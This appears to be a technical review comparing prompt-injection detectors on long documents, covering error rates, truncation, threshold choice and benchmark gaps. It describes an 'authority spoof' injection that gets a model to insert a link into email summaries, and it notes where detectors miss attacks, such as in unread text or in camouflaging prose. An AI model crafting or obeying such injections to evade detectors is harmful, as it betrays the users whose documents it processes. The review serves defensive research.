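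Liu and colleagues compared six handwritten attacks and tested the detectors only against the most successful one, which they call authority spoof. The injected text is written as if it came from someone with authority over the task, such as the conference's organising committee or a senior engineer. With GPT-4.1 as the main model and no defence, this attack got the link into 68% of email summaries, while the other five succeeded in at most 2%. The version for paper review is about 130 words, or roughly 170 tokens, so it fits in a 512-token window.

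### Error rates of the detectors

The table shows results on the synthetic documents for six of the nine detectors. Each cell gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of harmless documents flagged.

| Detector | Paper review | Résumé screening | Email summary | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's DeBERTa | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 62% / 4% | 42% / 0% | 98% / 1% | 37% / 0% |
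| Prompt Guard 2 | 0% / 75% | 0% / 41% | 0% / 95% | 5% / 73% |
| Attention Tracker | 3% / 43% | 0% / 35% | 21% / 43% | 19% / 23% |
| DataSentinel | 0% / 100% | 0% / 99% | 14% / 77% | 0% / 54% |
| PIShield | 34% / 0% | 45% / 0% | 85% / 0% | 13% / 0% |

Attention Tracker checks whether a language model's attention moves from the original instruction to an injected one. DataSentinel is a language model fine-tuned in a simulated contest with an attacker. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that classifies a document from a language model's activations. Two of the three detectors left out of the table flagged every synthetic document, attacked or not, and the third flagged none.

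At detection rates averaged over the four tasks, PIShield would catch about 11 of the 20 attacks in a collection of 1,000 documents. Attention Tracker would catch 18 but raise about 353 false alarms, and Prompt Guard 2 would catch all or nearly all 20 but raise 696. PIShield raised no false alarms on 400 harmless documents, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.7%, or seven false alarms in the same collection.

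The real documents gave similar results. PIShield again flagged no harmless documents, but it missed 18% of attacks in code, 42% in papers, 67% in emails and 74% in résumés. Prompt Guard 2 missed no attacks but flagged between 46% and 100% of harmless documents.

### Whether truncation explains the misses

Liu and colleagues don't specify how detectors with a 512-token limit received these documents. The success rates in their main attack test match those for end positions in all four tasks, so they seem to have put the injection at the end by default. If each document was cut to its first 512 tokens, a detector would have received the same text with and without the injection.

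Truncation of this kind would show up in the error rates. A detector that receives identical texts gives identical verdicts. If it flags a share *x* of the harmless documents, it also flags *x* of the attacked ones and misses the rest, so

false positive rate + false negative rate = *x* + (1 − *x*) = 1.

The DeBERTa detector fits this pattern in every task, with rates of 0% and 100%. That doesn't prove truncation, since a detector that received the full text but detected no injections would have the same rates. Prompt Guard 1's rates for paper review add up to only 66%. If the harmless papers are the attacked ones without the injection, its verdict must have changed on at least 34% of them when the injection was added, so it received at least part of the injected text. By the same reasoning, Prompt Guard 2 and PIShield received some of it.

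The DeBERTa detector would probably have missed most attacks even with full coverage. Zou and colleagues ran Protect AI's second detector on long texts in segments, so that it processed all of the text. It still missed 69% of attacks in one collection and 89% in another. On four collections of short texts, it missed 81% to 100%.

Length alone doesn't explain such misses, according to an experiment in *Confidently Wrong*. Protect AI's second detector scored a harmlessly worded instruction at 0.007 when it was surrounded by 600 characters of an ordinary document, and at 0.600 when it was surrounded by the same length of meaningless filler. The ordinary document hid the instruction, while filler alone made it easier to detect.

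### Prompt Guard 2's false alarms

One of the detectors that flagged everything in LongPIBench is a DistilBERT model. Liu, who re-evaluated fifteen other detectors in October 2026, excluded what appears to be the same model as unusable. It flagged every harmless excerpt of 80 to 220 words from software documentation and two of five plain sentences such as "The weather is nice today," so long documents weren't the cause of its false alarms.

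Prompt Guard 2's false alarm rates are harder to explain. In Liu's tests, its two versions flagged at most 0.6% of harmless tool outputs and 0.3% of ordinary text, which included business emails. In LongPIBench, it flagged 41% to 95% of harmless synthetic documents. More windows mean more chances for a false alarm, but if each window had a 0.6% false alarm rate and errors were independent, a document would need 88 windows to reach 41% and about 500 to reach 95%. Five hundred adjoining windows hold about 255,000 tokens, far more than the documents in the benchmark.

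Either Prompt Guard 2 makes many more errors on windows from papers and email threads than on Liu's texts, or the two studies ran it differently. LongPIBench might have used another threshold or passed whole documents to the model, which was built for 512 tokens. LongPIBench doesn't report these settings, so developers considering Prompt Guard 2 should measure its false positive rate on their own documents before ruling it out.

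### Smaller segments and the threshold

Liu and colleagues also applied the maximum rule to segments of different sizes. Smaller segments reduced misses and raised false alarms for most detectors, and no size gave a good balance.

Liu and colleagues conclude that segmentation alone isn't enough to make existing detectors robust, but they don't report adjusting the threshold for each segment size, and shorter segments call for a stricter one. Adjusting the threshold can make a large difference. DeFuse flagged every harmless 2,000-word text at a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold just high enough to avoid all false alarms at each length, it would have caught between 95.4% and 99.8% of attacks across the seven lengths that Szczepaniak and colleagues tested. DeFuse had the advantage of familiar injections, so the detectors in LongPIBench might improve much less.

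### How position and length affect the main model

LongPIBench also measures how often the main model obeys an injection, which is different from how often a detector notices it. The success rates by position used earlier to weight a sample, such as 53% at the front of the code and 87% at the end, measure how often the model obeyed. Liu and colleagues didn't report detection rates by position, so the results don't show whether a detector that reads everything is more likely to miss an injection in the middle.

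One experiment tested the effect of length by varying how much of the paper the model received while keeping the attack and the paper the same. The table gives the attack's success rate.

| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text, not a classifier. It receives the full text, so its failure on full papers can't be the result of unread text. PromptLocate starts with a detector, DataSentinel, then tries to find and delete the injected passage.

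The last row probably shows averages over all four tasks rather than results for papers alone, because its values, including those for four defences not shown here, are identical to such averages elsewhere in the study. The separate figures for paper review are 56% for PromptLocate and 100% for MetaSecAlign, which would make the effect of length even larger. The study also names Llama as the model, but the undefended success rates behind those averages, 97% for emails and 94% for code, match its results for Qwen3-8B instead. The direction of the effect is credible, but the exact numbers need checking.

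### Why PIShield did better in its own tests

PIShield passes the document through a language model and takes the activations of the last token at one layer. If *h* is that list of numbers, the score is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))),

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A score above 0.5 counts as an attack. A probe that scores every token can pick up an injection wherever it appears, but PIShield depends on the language model to carry some trace of the injection to the end of the document.

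Zou and colleagues tested it on two collections of 100 long texts, one made of Wikipedia paragraphs and the other of stories. Each text has at most 10,000 words. The table compares the error ranges on these collections with those on LongPIBench's synthetic documents.

| Detector | Attacks missed, Zou and colleagues | Harmless texts flagged, Zou and colleagues | Attacks missed, LongPIBench | Harmless texts flagged, LongPIBench |
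|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0–2% | 0–2% | 13–85% | 0% |
| Protect AI's DeBERTa | 69–89% | 13–22% | 100% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0% | 33–35% | 37–98% | 0–4% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 98–99% | 0–21% | 23–43% |
| DataSentinel | 0% | 100% | 0–14% | 54–100% |

Three people are authors of both papers, so rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain PIShield's worse results. But the attacks differed. Zou and colleagues inserted the same instruction three times at random positions to simulate a stronger attack. Repetition may make an attack more persuasive, but it also gives a detector more to find. Their instruction was a plain command to give a certain answer to a certain question. PIShield is designed to detect instructions, and the authority spoof mixes its commands with praise for the paper and claims about awards.

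The texts were also more like PIShield's training data. Its 20,000 training examples include Wikipedia passages of 100 to 10,000 words, half of them with an instruction at a random position. LongPIBench's papers, résumés, emails and code look quite different. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because PIShield missed only 2% of attacks in the stories, which also differ from Wikipedia.

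The threshold may account for some of the misses. A detector with no false alarms on 400 documents might catch more attacks at a lower threshold and still raise few false alarms, but LongPIBench reports results at only one setting. The choice of language model can also matter. When Zou and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the 70-billion-parameter one, the share of attacks missed in the stories rose from 2% to 15%. But the choice of model probably doesn't explain the gap between the studies, because LongPIBench names the same 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for its tests of defences.

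Prompt Guard 1's errors reversed between the two studies, probably in part because of how the researchers read its output. Zou and colleagues discarded its "jailbreak" label and relied on the "injection" label, which Meta later dropped as too broad. A developer who relies on a published error rate without using the same settings may get very different results.

PIShield could also raise more false alarms on other documents. Zou and colleagues warn that it may flag text that normally contains instructions, such as a software manual, and neither study tested it on a collection of long manuals.

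### Results at a 1% false positive rate

Liu's re-evaluation compares detectors at the same false positive rate to avoid arbitrary thresholds. It uses harmless and injected tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, along with emails, tables and code from BIPIA. For eight of the fifteen detectors, the table shows the share of injections each caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
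|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A good result on one benchmark is weak evidence of a good result on another. PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. Its published training data contain 1,116 BIPIA inputs, with the surrounding emails, tables or code. They also contain 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used on τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard did no better on these instructions, catching 52.1% of the outputs that contained one and 55.8% of those with an unfamiliar instruction. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that have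 the same form as its training inputs.

Injections containing instructions for an unrelated but harmless task were the hardest to detect. PIGuard caught 93% of them on BIPIA, the next best detector caught 39%, and the rest caught no more than 20%.

These rates are optimistic because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts that he used for the test, and because the attackers didn't adapt. Liu also doesn't break the results down by length, so little can be learned from them about long documents. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on tool outputs, truncates its input at 2,048 tokens. A developer could cover the 20,000-token report with ten windows of that size, but the detector flagged 1.1% of short harmless excerpts at its default threshold. If that rate held for each window and the errors were independent, it would flag about 10% of harmless reports of that length.

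### Attempts to isolate the effect of length

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* groups its results by prompt length, and no family of detectors was consistently best across the groups. Some detectors did better on longer prompts, where the attacks were more explicit, and missed attacks in short prompts, which had fewer clues. Length and wording changed together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

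Prudnikovas (2025), in *LLM based prompt injection detection accuracy and its relationship to the context*, padded injections with up to 50,000 tokens of news text and asked general language models to detect them. Accuracy didn't fall steadily with length, but the design is too weak to rely on. The test had 1,001 injections and only three harmless inputs, so a model that flagged every input would have been 99.7% accurate. Each length also used a different article, and only some of the models were tested at the greatest length.

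The benchmark in *MINE* has a better design. It pairs each of 694 short passages with an expanded version of 3,376 to 4,734 words that keeps the same question and answer. Running a detector on both versions shows how much the added text changes its verdicts. Adding a third version, padded with meaningless filler, would help separate the effect of length from that of the camouflage seen in *Confidently Wrong*.

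### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these tests used random windows, so the detection rates calculated earlier still depend on an assumed recall per window. That recall is hard to guess because the benchmarks differ so much.

The attackers in LongPIBench and in Liu's tests also don't adapt to the detector or to its choice of windows. Zou and colleagues let an attacker with full access to PIShield optimise the injected text, and PIShield missed at most 2% of those attacks, but all of them were in short texts. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that leading defences were vulnerable to adaptive attacks and had particular trouble when the injected task resembled the user's own. BrowseSafe++ tested an attacker who could revise the text up to 64 times, but its detector read every page in full, so the attacker had no unread text to exploit. An attacker who learns which parts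 of a document go unread and moves the injection there remains untested.

LongPIBench gives the main model one document in a single call, with no tools or later steps. Liu's texts come from agent benchmarks, but Liu replayed a fixed list of correct tool calls without running an agent. The detectors scored each output separately. Neither test can show whether a detector would catch instructions split between two tool results, or how an early miss affects the rest of an agent's work.

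Few of the studies report delay and accuracy for the same long inputs. Zou and colleagues give an average of 33 milliseconds per text for PIShield and 12 for Protect AI's detector, but they don't give separate times for texts of up to 10,000 words. LongPIBench reports error rates but no processing times. BrowseSafe++ comes closest, reporting both accuracy and time per page, but only for web pages and only when the detector reads every window. A developer with a limit of 100 milliseconds can't tell from these results which detector would catch the most attacks in a 50-page report.
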